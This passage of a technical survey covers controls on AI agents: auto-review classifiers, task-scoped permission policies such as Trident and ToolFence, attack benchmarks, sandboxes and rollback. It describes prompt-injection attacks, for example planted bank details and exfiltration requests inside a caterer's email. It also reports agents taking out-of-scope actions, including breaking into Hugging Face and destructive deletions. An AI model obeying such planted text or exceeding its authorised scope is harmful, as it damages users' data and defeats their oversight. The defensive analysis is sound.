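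More information does not guarantee a better decision. When Yang and colleagues stated the rules explicitly, Codex's reviewer rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only medium in risk, and approved 16 of them. It usually explained that the effects were small or reversible. A reviewer could easily say the same about deleting a few old session files.

#### The retrospective test

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran without auto-review. OpenAI later applied auto-review to records of some of their runs and reported that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

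But OpenAI calls the experiment preliminary and gives no figures. Flagging "most" dangerous actions also leaves some unflagged, and with so many agents working at once, one successful route could be enough. A replay can't show what the agents would have done after a refusal. They might have stopped or tried something the reviewer would have approved.

### Why neither company calls it a guarantee

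Anthropic says protection based on a model will never be fully effective and "can't stand alone". Its documentation recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a hard guarantee, partly because the classifier can lose a limit the user stated earlier if the harness shortens a long conversation. Trębacz and colleagues likewise do not expect model reviewers to provide firm guarantees, and they add that auto-review does not defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

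Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production. This advice concerns a few actions that the user already knows are important, whereas the study in which people stopped fewer than one dangerous command in seven had them answer a stream of mostly routine prompts. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for ordinary tasks, then turns it off and checks every call when the agent is changing production infrastructure.

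The shop's developer can't rely on noticing when to switch, because a staging task may not look like a change to production. The shop could instead add an ask rule for its usual deletion commands on the shared volume, so that Claude Code asks the developer even in auto mode. The rule would miss other commands that delete files, and the prompt would still show only the command. The shop could also route deletions through a small tool that counts the affected files and lists the sites that use them, so that the developer sees "412 files, used by staging and production" before deciding.

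## Permissions derived from the task

A reviewer who judges each action separately has to work out what the user meant each time. The online shop could work this out once, by turning the developer's request into permissions before the agent starts and revoking them when the task ends. This task-scoped policy can be much narrower than a role or a project-wide allow-list because it only has to cover one job.

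In several research systems from 2025 and 2026, a language model writes a policy based on the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It does this before it reads anything an attacker wrote, so planted text can't influence the rules. The agent then starts work, and ordinary code compares each of its tool calls with the policy. A malicious email may still lead the agent to propose a harmful call, but it can't change how the code checks that call.

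Many requests don't contain enough information to write a complete policy. If a user writes "pay the caterer's invoice", the agent learns the amount only from the invoice, which an attacker may have altered. The systems differ mainly in how they handle information that arrives after the agent has started.

### Trident's automaton

*Trident* (2026) describes an agent that uses three language models. A planner chooses the tool calls but never reads untrusted text. A second model reads that text but can't call tools. A third writes the policy from the user's request, the tool descriptions and the administrator's standing rules, and receives no output from the other two. A reference monitor, which is ordinary code, checks the output of all three.

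The policy is a finite automaton, which is a set of states connected by permitted moves. Each move names a tool and has a guard, which is a condition the call must meet. A guard can test the call's arguments, whether each argument came from a trusted source, and values saved from earlier calls. The policy allows a call only if it fits a move from the current state. An automaton can therefore restrict the order and number of calls. A rule that checks each call separately can't do this, so it might approve several payments that are each under a $5,000 cap but together exceed it.

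Trident has three layers of policy:

- The administrator writes the root policy, which covers every task. Neither the agent nor the user can change it.
- The task ceiling narrows the root policy to what this request could need.
- The task policy contains what the agent may do at the moment.

Before the task starts, the monitor checks that each layer fits inside the one above it. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, then:

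A(initial task policy) ⊆ A(task ceiling) ⊆ A(root policy)

It makes the same check on the permitted sequences of calls.

#### The caterer's email

In the paper's main example, a manager, Jane, has forwarded an email from a caterer. The user asks the agent to do what the email requires, pay from the team account and tell Jane when it is done. The root policy permits payments up to $5,000 to any of three vendors in the company's records. The task ceiling permits one such payment, plus messages to Jane and one vendor contact.

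At the start, the task policy allows the agent only to read Jane's email and reply to it. It saves the sender's address and permits a reply to that address alone. It has no payment rule yet, because the user didn't name the vendor. Instead, the policy-writing model selects a template from the administrator's library. The template permits one payment of at most $5,000 to an account θ, provided that θ comes from a vendor record. The task then proceeds as follows:

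1. The planner asks the reading model to fill in a form about the email. The planner receives two of the answers, whether there is an invoice and which of the three vendors sent it. The amount and a draft reply stay sealed, so the planner can pass them to a tool but can't read them.
2. The planner looks up the vendor in the company's records. The monitor copies the account number from the record into the template, which creates a payment rule for that account. It fills in the contact's address in the same way.
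3. The planner proposes the payment. The monitor checks the account and the cap, makes the payment and removes the rule.
4. The planner writes to the vendor contact and to Jane.

Suppose an attacker has added two lines to the email. One gives new bank details, and the other asks for the attendees' names and dietary needs to be sent to an outside address. The new account doesn't come from a vendor record and the address isn't on file, so the root policy rejects both calls without asking the user, who might approve them by mistake. But the attacker could still inflate the invoice up to the cap, because there is no trusted record of what the company owes.

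#### Counting the attacker's influence

The form's answers give an attacker some influence over the plan. Trident measures this influence in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers. A yes-or-no answer counts as 1 bit and a choice of three vendors as about 1.58, and together they allow six combinations. The administrator sets a budget β for these answers and another, σ, for the signals the planner receives about whether a call succeeded. *Trident* proves that, with everything else held fixed, an attacker can produce at most 2^(β+σ) different sequences of visible actions.

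In practice, this limit is very loose. A typical run on the paper's benchmark used roughly 24 to 36 bits in total, enough for 17 million to 69 billion sequences. Even one bit can select a harmful action if the policy permits it, so what the policy permits matters more than the budget.

#### Calls outside the task policy

If a call passes the root policy but not the narrower layers, the monitor usually asks the user, who can approve that exact call once. But if every argument comes from a trusted source, the monitor approves the call without asking. This is a reasonable defence against planted text, since no attacker could have shaped the call, but it doesn't protect against honest mistakes, which are the shop's main worry. The shop would therefore have to put its most important limits in the root policy.

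### ToolFence's typed plan

ToolFence, whose payment rules appeared in the section on allow-lists, uses a model to compile the request into a typed plan. The model works from a reviewed list that gives each tool an effect label, such as "read", "communication", "financial" or "delete", and marks as sensitive the arguments that determine what the call has authority over. If the model proposes a different label, the controller replaces it with the reviewed one, so the model can't get a deletion treated as a read.

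At the shop, a permission to clear sessions might look like this:

| Part of the permission | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Tool | Delete sessions |
| Effect | Delete |
| Folder (sensitive) | Must match the folder in a trusted record |
| Note for the log (not sensitive) | Anything the agent chooses |
| Stage of the task | After the agent has listed the sessions |
| Uses | One |

The monitor reserves a use before it runs the call. If the call fails cleanly, the agent gets the use back. If the outcome is unknown, the use stays reserved, so a request that times out can't lead to a second deletion.

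If the plan omits a step that the task needs, a separate model reviews the agent's proposal and can add a permission for that step. ToolFence stores the form of each approved permission without its values, which halved the number of these reviews.

Li and colleagues measured what each part contributes by removing it. They used Llama 3.3 70B on Agent Security Bench (ASB), which tests agents with planted text and poisoned memory:

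| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% |
| Full ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% |
| Without argument rules | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| Without new permissions during the task | 4.8% | 35.8% |

The argument rules provide much of the security. The last row shows that the first plan was often incomplete, since without later additions to it the agent finished fewer tasks than it did with no defence.

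Another test used 285 unauthorised calls and 227 legitimate ones, mostly based on proposals from the model Qwen3-8B. A check on the tool's name alone accepted 89% of the unauthorised calls. Also checking the argument's source reduced this to 81%, adding the stage of the task reduced it to 41%, and adding the number of uses reduced it to 1.8%. No version refused a legitimate call. The last two reductions look large partly because Li and colleagues had supplemented the test with calls made at the wrong stage and repeated calls. The five unauthorised calls that were still accepted all came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord, so checking the number's source couldn't catch them.

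### Who writes the policy and when it can change

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy-writing model read tool results and propose policy updates during the task. A solver, a program that tests logical formulas, then compares the calls allowed by the old and new versions. If the new version allows no additional calls, the system applies it automatically; otherwise, the update needs approval.

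In Progent's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent messages to Slack, so the model proposes adding tools to read mail and post to Slack, which is an expansion. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model restricts posts to that name, which is a narrowing. Progent can adapt to needs that nobody anticipated, which Trident can do only if the user steps in. But planted text can also lead the model to propose an expansion, and security then depends on whoever decides whether to approve it.

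In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) have the services that receive an agent's calls work out what the task permits. In their system, PAuth, a user might sign the request "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account". A model at Chase translates the request into a short program, and ordinary code then extracts the one transfer Chase should expect. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi but asks the user about a payment of $101. No fixed scope could express "a quarter of the balance". The drawbacks are that every service involved receives the text of the request and pays for a model to interpret it.

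| System | Who writes the policy | When it can change | What it can express |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trident | A model that receives no tool output | When a trusted record fills in a template, or the user confirms an amendment | Order, number and arguments of calls |
| ToolFence | A model that receives the request and a reviewed tool list | When a second model approves a missing step | Effects, argument sources, stages and uses |
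| Progent | A model that reads tool results before proposing updates | Narrowing at any time, expansion with approval | Conditions on tools and arguments |
| PAuth | Each service, from the signed request | When the user submits a new task | Values calculated from other services' replies |

MiniScope (2025) chooses among existing permissions. It arranges them in a hierarchy, where a broad OAuth scope includes narrower ones, then uses an optimiser to find a minimal set that covers the task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether there is only one best answer. There may often be more than one. The shop's agent might repair the login either by restarting the staging server or by editing its settings, and neither permission includes the other, so the principle of least privilege doesn't settle which to grant.

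*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) treats tool permissions as a balance between "excessive agency", where an agent keeps permissions it doesn't need, and "insufficient agency", where it fails to use tools the task requires. A policy that stops every attack can therefore still be poor if the agent can't do its job.

### CaMeL and the origin of data

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) fixes the agent's plan as well as its permissions. One model writes a program in a restricted form of Python from the user's request alone. A second, isolated model extracts values from untrusted text when the program needs them. An interpreter runs the program, labels each value with its origin and carries the labels through every calculation. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks whether data with those labels may go to the call's destination.

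These labels can stop misuse that a rule about tools would allow. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that a sandbox which permits email also permits a plausible-looking email containing stolen data. CaMeL can refuse to send that email based on where its contents came from. The paper criticises CaMeL's use of Python, whose flexible types and error handling make a program's data flow hard to analyse in advance, and recommends a simpler language built for security.

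The fixed plan is a serious restriction because the agent can't choose its next step based on what it reads. *Trident* reports 1,215 runs of CaMeL with GPT-4.1 on tasks that mostly require such choices. CaMeL completed the task in 116 runs. In 574 runs, it refused a call that contained nothing from an attacker, only because the call depended on untrusted data.

The labels also wouldn't be enough for the shop, because they could show that a folder's path came from the staging server's settings but not that the live site uses the same folder.

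### Results of the tests

*Trident* compares three of these systems under the same conditions, using GPT-4.1 and granting every approval request. One benchmark is AgentDojo. The other, ReplanInject, is the paper's own set of 45 tasks, in 43 of which untrusted content determines part of the plan:

| System | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo tasks completed under attack | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | Cost per AgentDojo run | ReplanInject tasks completed under attack |
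| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 82.5% | 56.9% | 34.1% | $0.012 | 20.2% |
| CaMeL | 42.3% | 46.4% | 0.0% | $0.034 | 9.8% |
| Progent | 76.3% | 64.0% | 4.6% | $0.028 | 35.4% |
| Trident | 68.0% | 64.0% | 0.1% | $0.119 | 54.2% |

ReplanInject suits Trident, which was built for the kind of tasks it contains. On that benchmark, 3.4% to 4.8% of attacks on Trident succeeded, depending on the model, when the user granted every request. For Progent, the range was 7.0% to 41.8%, because planted text could widen its policy.

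No ReplanInject attack on Trident succeeded when the simulated user rejected every request that showed the attacker's call. Anthropic's test of approval prompts suggests that real users are unlikely to be so careful. Trident issued about one approval request per attacked run, and more than 90% of these requests did not show the attacker's call.

The remaining results come from different tests and can't rank the systems, except that ToolFence and CaMeL took the same AgentDojo test:

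| System | Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded | Effect on legitimate work | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ToolFence | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | Tasks completed: 66.3% → 64.3% | 1.63 times the running time |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | Tasks completed: 66.3% → 43.1% | 12.95 times the running time |
| ToolFence | ASB, Qwen3-max | 40.2% → 4.2% | Tasks completed: 71.5% → 67.2% | Not measured with this model |
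| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | 6% of policy updates needed approval | Not reported |
| PAuth | AuthBench, GPT-4.1 | None of 634 off-task calls ran unapproved | 29 of 100 tasks needed the user's approval | $0.002 to $0.038 per task across four models |

Sharma and colleagues built AuthBench by extending AgentDojo to test permissions. When they rewrote its tasks to include every missing detail, all 100 ran without any questions to the user.

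### Vague requests, mistaken policies and office tools

In one of the 29 PAuth tasks, the user asked for a reminder to book a table without giving a time, so the calendar service couldn't determine which entry to expect. PAuth prompts the user when a detail like this is missing. A system that guesses would produce a broader policy, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous task can lead Progent to grant more than the minimum permissions.

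Trident's results follow the same pattern. It completed every run of the two tasks whose requests named each action, but only 22% to 41% of attacked runs when the actions depended on the content. When the request amounted to little more than "do what this email says", between 14% and 28% of attacks succeeded if the user approved every permission request. In such cases, no policy can reliably separate the user's wishes from the attacker's, because the user has let the email determine the actions.

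Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem. They suggest that the agent fill in the details and show the user the completed request to sign. This would work well when a request leaves out a time, but it wouldn't catch a harmful deletion if the developer didn't know that the volume was shared.

The model that writes the policy can also make mistakes. Sharma and colleagues argue that they will nearly always cause an unnecessary question and hardly ever let a bad call through, because the mistaken rule would have to match the bad call by chance, and there are a great many possible account numbers and amounts. This is convincing for payments but less so for infrastructure, where the parameter that matters may have only two possible values, "staging" and "production".

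Most of these tests use office tools. AgentDojo and ReplanInject cover banking, Slack, travel and workspace tasks, in which an argument such as the recipient usually identifies whom the call affects. A shell command gives much less information about what it will affect. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies the approach to a coding agent, and its system fixes a ceiling before any text from the repository is available. The system labels file edits as writes and shell commands as execution, but an "execution" label doesn't show which files a command will delete.

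The tests also measure resistance to attackers. The closest match to the shop's problem is a group of 16 attacks in ReplanInject that used no address or account belonging to the attacker, such as deleting one of the user's own files. These attacks succeeded against Trident 0.9% of the time when the user granted every request. But an agent can also make mistakes without an attacker. Trident's designers read 48 failed runs and found that the planner had chosen the wrong record, value or tool in 27. Such a mistake leaves a task unfinished in an office benchmark, but it could cause a deletion on a shared disk.

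### A policy for the shop

Suppose the developer writes: "Clear the expired sessions on staging, then restart the staging site." Suppose also that the agent has a few narrow tools instead of a shell. A task policy in Trident's style could be:

| State | Permitted call | Guard | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | List the sessions in folder f | A trusted record gives f as the staging session folder | Listed (save f and the list) |
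| Listed | Delete sessions | Same folder f, only files on the saved list, all expired | Cleared |
| Cleared | Restart a site | The site is staging | Done |

The policy permits each call once. The agent can't delete sessions it hasn't listed, switch to another folder or restart production. It also can't touch customers' uploads, the state file or the package cache, because no rule covers them.

But the policy is still unsafe if customers' sessions are in folder f. They expire too, and some shops keep expired sessions to restore a customer's basket. The guard needs to test what else depends on the folder. In the notation of the section on shared storage, a change to the folder must not affect anything in F, the set of forbidden resources:

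Reach({f}) ∩ F = ∅

The shop should put this condition in the root policy and apply it to every call that changes something. If the condition were only in the task policy, Trident could approve a call that violated it, as long as all the arguments came from trusted sources. Replacing the hand-written root policies with generic ones barely changed the results on ReplanInject, but at the shop the root policy would be the main protection.

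To evaluate the condition, the monitor needs several facts that the developer's request doesn't contain:

| Fact | What could happen if it is missing or wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Every site that reads or writes folder f | The agent deletes customers' sessions, and every check passes |
| The folder's other names, including links and mounts | A staging path leads to the live site's folder |
| Everything the restart tool changes | A restart that also applies the shared state file alters production |
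| When the record was last correct | A change made during the task turns a safe deletion into a harmful one |

Trident already requires each tool to declare which resources it reads and writes. It uses the declarations to track an attacker's influence, but the shop could also use them to look up dependencies. The shop would need to keep the dependency record where the agent can't edit it, and the monitor should read that record just before each change. If a resource has no entry, the monitor should refuse the call.

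An incomplete entry is more dangerous than a missing one. If the record lists only staging as a user of the folder, the model will write a sensible policy, the containment checks will succeed, and the monitor will enforce the policy exactly, but the agent will still log customers out. A better model or a stricter proof wouldn't help, because both would start from the same record.

The developer first asked the agent only to repair the login. No model could have derived this policy from that request, because nobody knew yet that old sessions were the cause. The first policy should therefore allow the agent only to read. Once the agent has found the cause, the developer can ask for the deletion in a second request, which is specific enough to produce a narrow policy.

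## Separate environments, reversible actions and reviewed plans

Command lists, credentials, reviewers and task policies can stop a wrong action only if someone has foreseen it or recorded what it would affect. The online shop can also set up its systems so that a wrong action does little damage.

### Separate accounts and disposable copies

A cloud account is a firmer boundary than a label such as "staging" because the provider enforces it on every request. If the shop keeps staging and production in separate accounts, a staging credential has no permissions in production unless someone grants them. In AWS, access from one account to another generally needs permission on both sides, whereas within one account a single careless edit can give staging access to production.

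Separate accounts don't help if the two environments still share a disk, or if the agent uses a developer's login that works in both. The account token that the PocketOS agent found worked in both.

An agent that needs realistic data can work on a disposable copy of the database. The shop restores a recent backup into the staging account, replaces customers' personal details with invented ones, and deletes the copy when the task ends. If the agent drops a table, the shop makes another copy. But the copy starts to go out of date immediately, and it exposes any personal details that the replacement step missed.

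Agents are bad at cleaning up after themselves, so it also helps to discard the whole environment, which removes both the leftovers and any damage to the system. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 combinations of agent and model full control of faulty systems, and rebuilt the systems before every attempt. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether a repair worked, 80.9% of those on whether it would last, and only 38.9% of those on whether they had cleaned up. A model that reviewed the logs flagged 27 of 16,511 commands as hazardous, including some destructive shortcuts.

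### Anthropic's three containment designs

Anthropic isolates its agents in three ways:

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What a failure can damage | Main costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | That container | Start-up time, no lasting workspace, no access to the user's own files |
| Claude Code | A sandbox on the user's computer | The local workspace | The user must understand shell commands |
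| Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | The folders the user has mounted | Starting a whole virtual machine, and less visibility for security tools |

Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code to reduce approval fatigue, and the number of permission prompts fell by 84%. The agent no longer has to ask before taking actions that affect only the workspace. The 84% figure does not measure how many accidents the sandbox prevented.

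A process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it, so planted text or a tired user can get a command exempted. Code can also run before any protection is in place. Three vulnerability reports described ways for a hostile project to act before the user had agreed to trust its folder. Anthropic fixed this by not reading a project's settings until the user agrees.

In Cowork's first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could authorize an exception. But whenever the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop out, leaving inside only the code that the agent runs. It also moved local tool servers out, because they were hard to audit inside the machine and broke when the machine was updated. Companies' security software still can't inspect what happens inside the machine.

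These designs protect the computer the agent works on, but they would not protect the shop's customers if the shop mounted the shared volume in the virtual machine or put a broad cloud credential there.

### What makes an action reversible

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring a system exactly:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever took the action can write that state back without another person's help.
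- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose the shop's agent deletes customers' sessions and the developer has a copy. The first two conditions may hold, but the third fails as soon as a customer is logged out halfway through an order.

Waghmare and Sufi sort agent tools into five classes, from R0, for tools that only read, to R4, which includes tools that send content to outsiders. They put 115 of 536 tools in R4. The labels are drafts. A reviewer working with an AI assistant rated 148 of the tools and agreed with only 75 of the labels.

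Four common measures make deletions easier to reverse:

| Measure | How it works | What can defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delayed deletion | The provider waits before it destroys the resource | Nobody notices in time, or the agent erases the contents instead |
| Deletion protection | The provider refuses to delete the resource until someone turns a setting off | A credential that can change the setting |
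| Versioned storage | Overwriting or deleting a file leaves the earlier version in place | Permission to delete old versions |
| Separate backups | The copies are in an account that the agent's credential doesn't cover | A backup job that has stopped working |

Railway's 48-hour delay is an example of the first, and Abdelwahab writes that the company now also delays deleting a volume's backups. Two days is long enough to notice a loss that stops a business the next morning, but it may be too short for a folder that nobody opens until the end of the month. The delay doesn't help when an agent deletes tables inside a running database.

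The credential that can delete the data should not be able to turn off the protection. If the shop's agent can delete the volume, it should not be allowed to change the volume's settings, shorten the waiting period or remove old versions.

Restoring a backup can erase changes made after it was saved. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, a person edited a file after the agent had changed it, and restoring the saved copy erased the person's edit. Merging kept both changes when they were in different paragraphs but left overlapping changes unresolved. *EvoUndo* (2026) describes similar attempts to undo one change to the software around an agent and keep a later one. Restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300 cases. Saving only the values that a change touched worked best when those values were known.

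If the shop's agent damages the shared volume at noon and the developer restores the 11 a.m. snapshot at 3 p.m., customers lose four hours of uploads. Restoring only the damaged folder would be better.

### A television season without a working backup

In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 had to postpone a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* because the finished edit had been deleted. The newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent deleted the season. Tom's Hardware and others repeated the claim.

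TV4 investigated and blamed human error. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster found no AI was involved. Aftonbladet relied on unnamed sources, and nobody has published evidence against TV4's finding, so the case should not count as an agent's mistake.

The backup failed too. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) cites Aftonbladet's estimate that hundreds of days of work were lost. The raw footage survived, so editors could recut the season, but the premiere moved from 22 November to 2027 (Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*).

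A team can't know that a backup works until it has restored something from it. The shop would test its backups every time it made a disposable database for the agent, because it would restore each one from a backup. If a restore failed, the developer would find out during routine work.

### Plan, check, apply

Terraform, the tool used in the DataTalks.Club deletion, can list its changes before making them. It compares a written description of the infrastructure with its state file and the live resources to work out what to create, change or destroy. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Destroy infrastructure*, the plan for removing an entire setup ends with "0 to add, 0 to change, 15 to destroy". Terraform then warns that there is no undo and waits for someone to type "yes".

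An agent can type "yes" too, so the prompt is not much of a check. A safer arrangement separates the agent from the credential that changes the cloud:

1. The agent edits the description and submits the edit for review.
2. A service with read-only access computes the plan and saves it.
3. A policy program rejects the plan if it breaks a fixed rule, such as "never destroy a database".
4. A person reads the plan and approves or rejects it.
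5. A second service, which holds the credential for making changes, runs the saved plan and nothing else.

If the state file has changed since step 2, Terraform refuses to run the saved plan. Software teams can already do the review in a pull request. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) notes that infrastructure changes usually arrive as pull requests, which combine a proposed change with a decision about whether to accept it.

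#### What a plan shows about shared resources

At the shop, one state file covers both staging and production. If the agent's edit for staging would also replace a production server, the plan lists that server, which a command would not show. The shop could have the policy program reject any staging change that affects a resource labelled "production".

But the plan covers infrastructure, not the data stored on it. The agent could delete every session file on the shared volume without changing anything that Terraform manages. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a plan is also limited to one workflow's records. If the shop managed production separately, a staging plan to destroy the shared volume would list one disk and not show that the live site uses it.

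A plan can also be wrong because the state file is wrong or missing. When Grigorev's state file was missing, Terraform planned to create the production systems again. A policy that checks only for deletions would have allowed that plan, so a long list of unexpected additions is as good a reason to stop as a deletion. Once the old state file was back in place, a plan for the destroy command would have listed the production database, and a careful reader could have stopped the command.

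Records also gradually become inaccurate. *RIVA* (2026) calls this configuration drift and attributes it to urgent manual fixes, automatic scaling and faults in providers' interfaces. Terraform refreshes the resources in its state file before it plans, so it can detect changes to them, but it does not look for resources that the file omits. Drift also produces more alerts than people read. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, ranked alerts by severity in more than 150 Terraform workspaces, which cut the number of alerts by 73% and kept 94% of the changes relevant to security. If the missed 6% included a change to a shared disk, that would still be a problem.

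### Undo for agents that operate clouds

Some researchers let an agent change a live system and reverse the changes that make things worse. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of four agents that repairs failing cloud services. Two agents with read-only access detect and diagnose the fault. A third attempts a repair, and a fourth undoes it if necessary.

STRATUS scores the severity μ of a system's state s from its alerts, its breaches of agreed service levels and its unhealthy machines, each with a weight:

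μ(s) = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × breaches + w₃ × unhealthy machines

A repair is a transaction of at most 20 commands. STRATUS records the state beforehand and compares the scores afterwards:

- If μ(after) ≤ μ(before), it keeps the changes.
- If μ(after) > μ(before), or the system has crashed, it restores the recorded state.

In one of the paper's examples, a repair installs a faulty version of a program, and the severity score rises from 15 to 24 and then 30. STRATUS undoes the steps in order, which returns the score to 15. Another repair raises the score from 12 to 18 but then lowers it to 9, so STRATUS keeps it.

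Chen and colleagues prove that severity between transactions never rises above its starting level. The proof assumes that only one agent writes at a time, that each transaction has a limited length and that undo restores the earlier state exactly. To support the last assumption, STRATUS rejects commands it cannot reverse or replaces them with ones it can. For instance, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

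With the model GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems on a benchmark called AIOpsLab, or 69.2%, compared with 46.2% for the next best agent. Undo made most of the difference:

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| One attempt only | 15.4% |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 23.1% |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 69.2% |

A failed repair often left the system harder to fix, so further attempts from that point seldom worked. STRATUS also solved half of the 18 problems on a second benchmark, ITBench, but in eight of them it used a quirk of the test that let it remove the fault by restarting a component. Restarting may not fix a persistent fault in a real system. These tests were small and used an old model, but the comparison with and without undo should matter for newer models too.

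The severity score would not protect the shop's customers. If an agent tried to erase their old uploads, no alert would fire and no machine would become unhealthy, so STRATUS would keep the change. The uploads would survive only because STRATUS moves files instead of deleting them.

#### Later designs

*POLAR* (2026) criticises STRATUS because people can examine the recovery steps only after the agent has acted. *CoAgent* (2026) does more of the recovery work in advance. Its designers write every tool in three parts: one saves what the undo will need, one performs the action and one reverses it. Before a tool deletes a database, for example, it saves the structure and all the rows. The system discards this copy once the agent's session commits its work, so fixing a mistake discovered the next day requires an ordinary backup.

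*ARBITER* (2026) applies a similar idea to Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. It saves the current settings, makes one limited change, watches the service for a set period, and restores the old settings if the service becomes less healthy. It does this for only two kinds of change, adding copies of a program and adjusting its processor allowance, which are among the easiest to reverse.

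Public reports of undo in everyday use are much less encouraging. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collected 128 reports of people using recovery features in 38 coding agents and similar products. Nineteen described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, and the other ten were unclear. Rollback fully recovered the work in one report out of 15. One user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and lost their own unsaved changes with it. A Kilo Code user found that the revert function left the sub-agents' edits in place.

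Most of this evidence comes from bug trackers, where people tend to file reports when something breaks, so the counts are not failure rates. The reports do show that an undo button can miss changes or remove the wrong ones. A team can check for both problems on test files before it needs the button.

### Effects outside the system

The main objection to relying on undo is that some effects can't be reversed. If an agent sends customers' data to an outsider, restoring a backup doesn't delete the outsider's copy. Hapuarachchi found no coding agent that could reverse the effects of its actions on outside systems.

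Some research systems run a compensating action instead, such as a refund for a payment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this works only if a compensating action exists and succeeds. The paper also describes a security analysis of five agent frameworks in which rolling an agent back could cause a double payment. The restored agent may have no record of the first payment, so the system has to log outside effects somewhere the rollback doesn't erase.

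When an action's effects can't be adequately reversed, designers delay it or require approval. CoAgent delays mail and payments until every agent ahead in its order has finished. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) blocks irreversible actions unless an operator authorises them separately, and *Parallax* (2026) recommends a person's approval for irreversible actions on outside systems. If routine changes can be undone, people have fewer requests to review and may read them more carefully.

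Even a reversible action can do harm before anyone reverses it. For example, customers can't place orders while their sessions are missing. In production, preventing mistakes is therefore better than undoing them. Reversing actions is suitable for staging and for mistakes that prevention misses.

### Cost and services that stay shared

Separation also means paying for a second database, disk and network, and keeping two sets of settings consistent. But the sharing that led to the DataTalks.Club deletion saved only a few dollars a month. A temporary environment costs little when nobody is using it, and a small team can start by separating the resources that hold data it couldn't rebuild.

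Some things, such as a company's network or its server quota, will stay shared however much the team spends. Li and colleagues give an example in which one agent is trying to delete a virtual machine permanently while another is trying to delete and recreate it. Each agent retries when its request fails, so timing determines whether the machine exists at the end.

The prototype, CloudWeaver, keeps one graph of all the resources and their dependencies, and checks each operation against it before passing the request to the provider. If an agent's request conflicts with another agent's, CloudWeaver tells it what the other agent is trying to do. In a test with six operations on Microsoft's cloud, running them one at a time took 33 seconds. Running them all at once took 18 seconds, but one operation failed. CloudWeaver completed all six in 26 seconds. The test was very small. The graph is also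 reliable only if every change goes through CloudWeaver or is added to the graph afterwards.

### Removing the arrows at the shop

In the shop's resource graph, the agent could reach three forbidden resources by following arrows, and the production database by finding credentials. Four changes would close those routes:

| Change | Route it removes | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the old deployment token from the staging server | Staging settings → production settings → production database | Finding every copy of the token |
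| Give staging its own volume | Shared volume → customers' sessions and uploads | A second disk and some test files |
| Split the state file in two | State file → production servers → production site | One careful migration |
| Give staging a private layer of the package cache | Package cache → next production build | Some repeated downloads |

The agent would then have permission to change only the staging application, volume, state file and cache layer. No arrow from these would lead to production, so the condition Reach(P) ∩ F = ∅ would hold. Moving staging into its own account would help preserve this separation, because a new connection to production would then usually need approval in both accounts.

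The shop should delete the token first, since that takes almost no effort and protects the database. It should protect the volume next, because the volume may hold the only copy of customers' uploads. The server and login sessions are less urgent, since developers can rebuild a server from its description and customers can log in again.

Delayed deletion, versioned storage and backups don't remove any arrows from the shop's graph, but the shop still needs these safeguards in case the graph omits a connection or someone makes a mistake in production. Running the agent in a virtual machine doesn't remove any arrows either, though it can keep the agent away from tokens on the developer's laptop.

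A repair that works on staging must eventually reach the live site, so one route to production has to remain. The shop can use a reviewed plan, in which the agent proposes the change, a developer reads the plan, and a separate service then makes the change.
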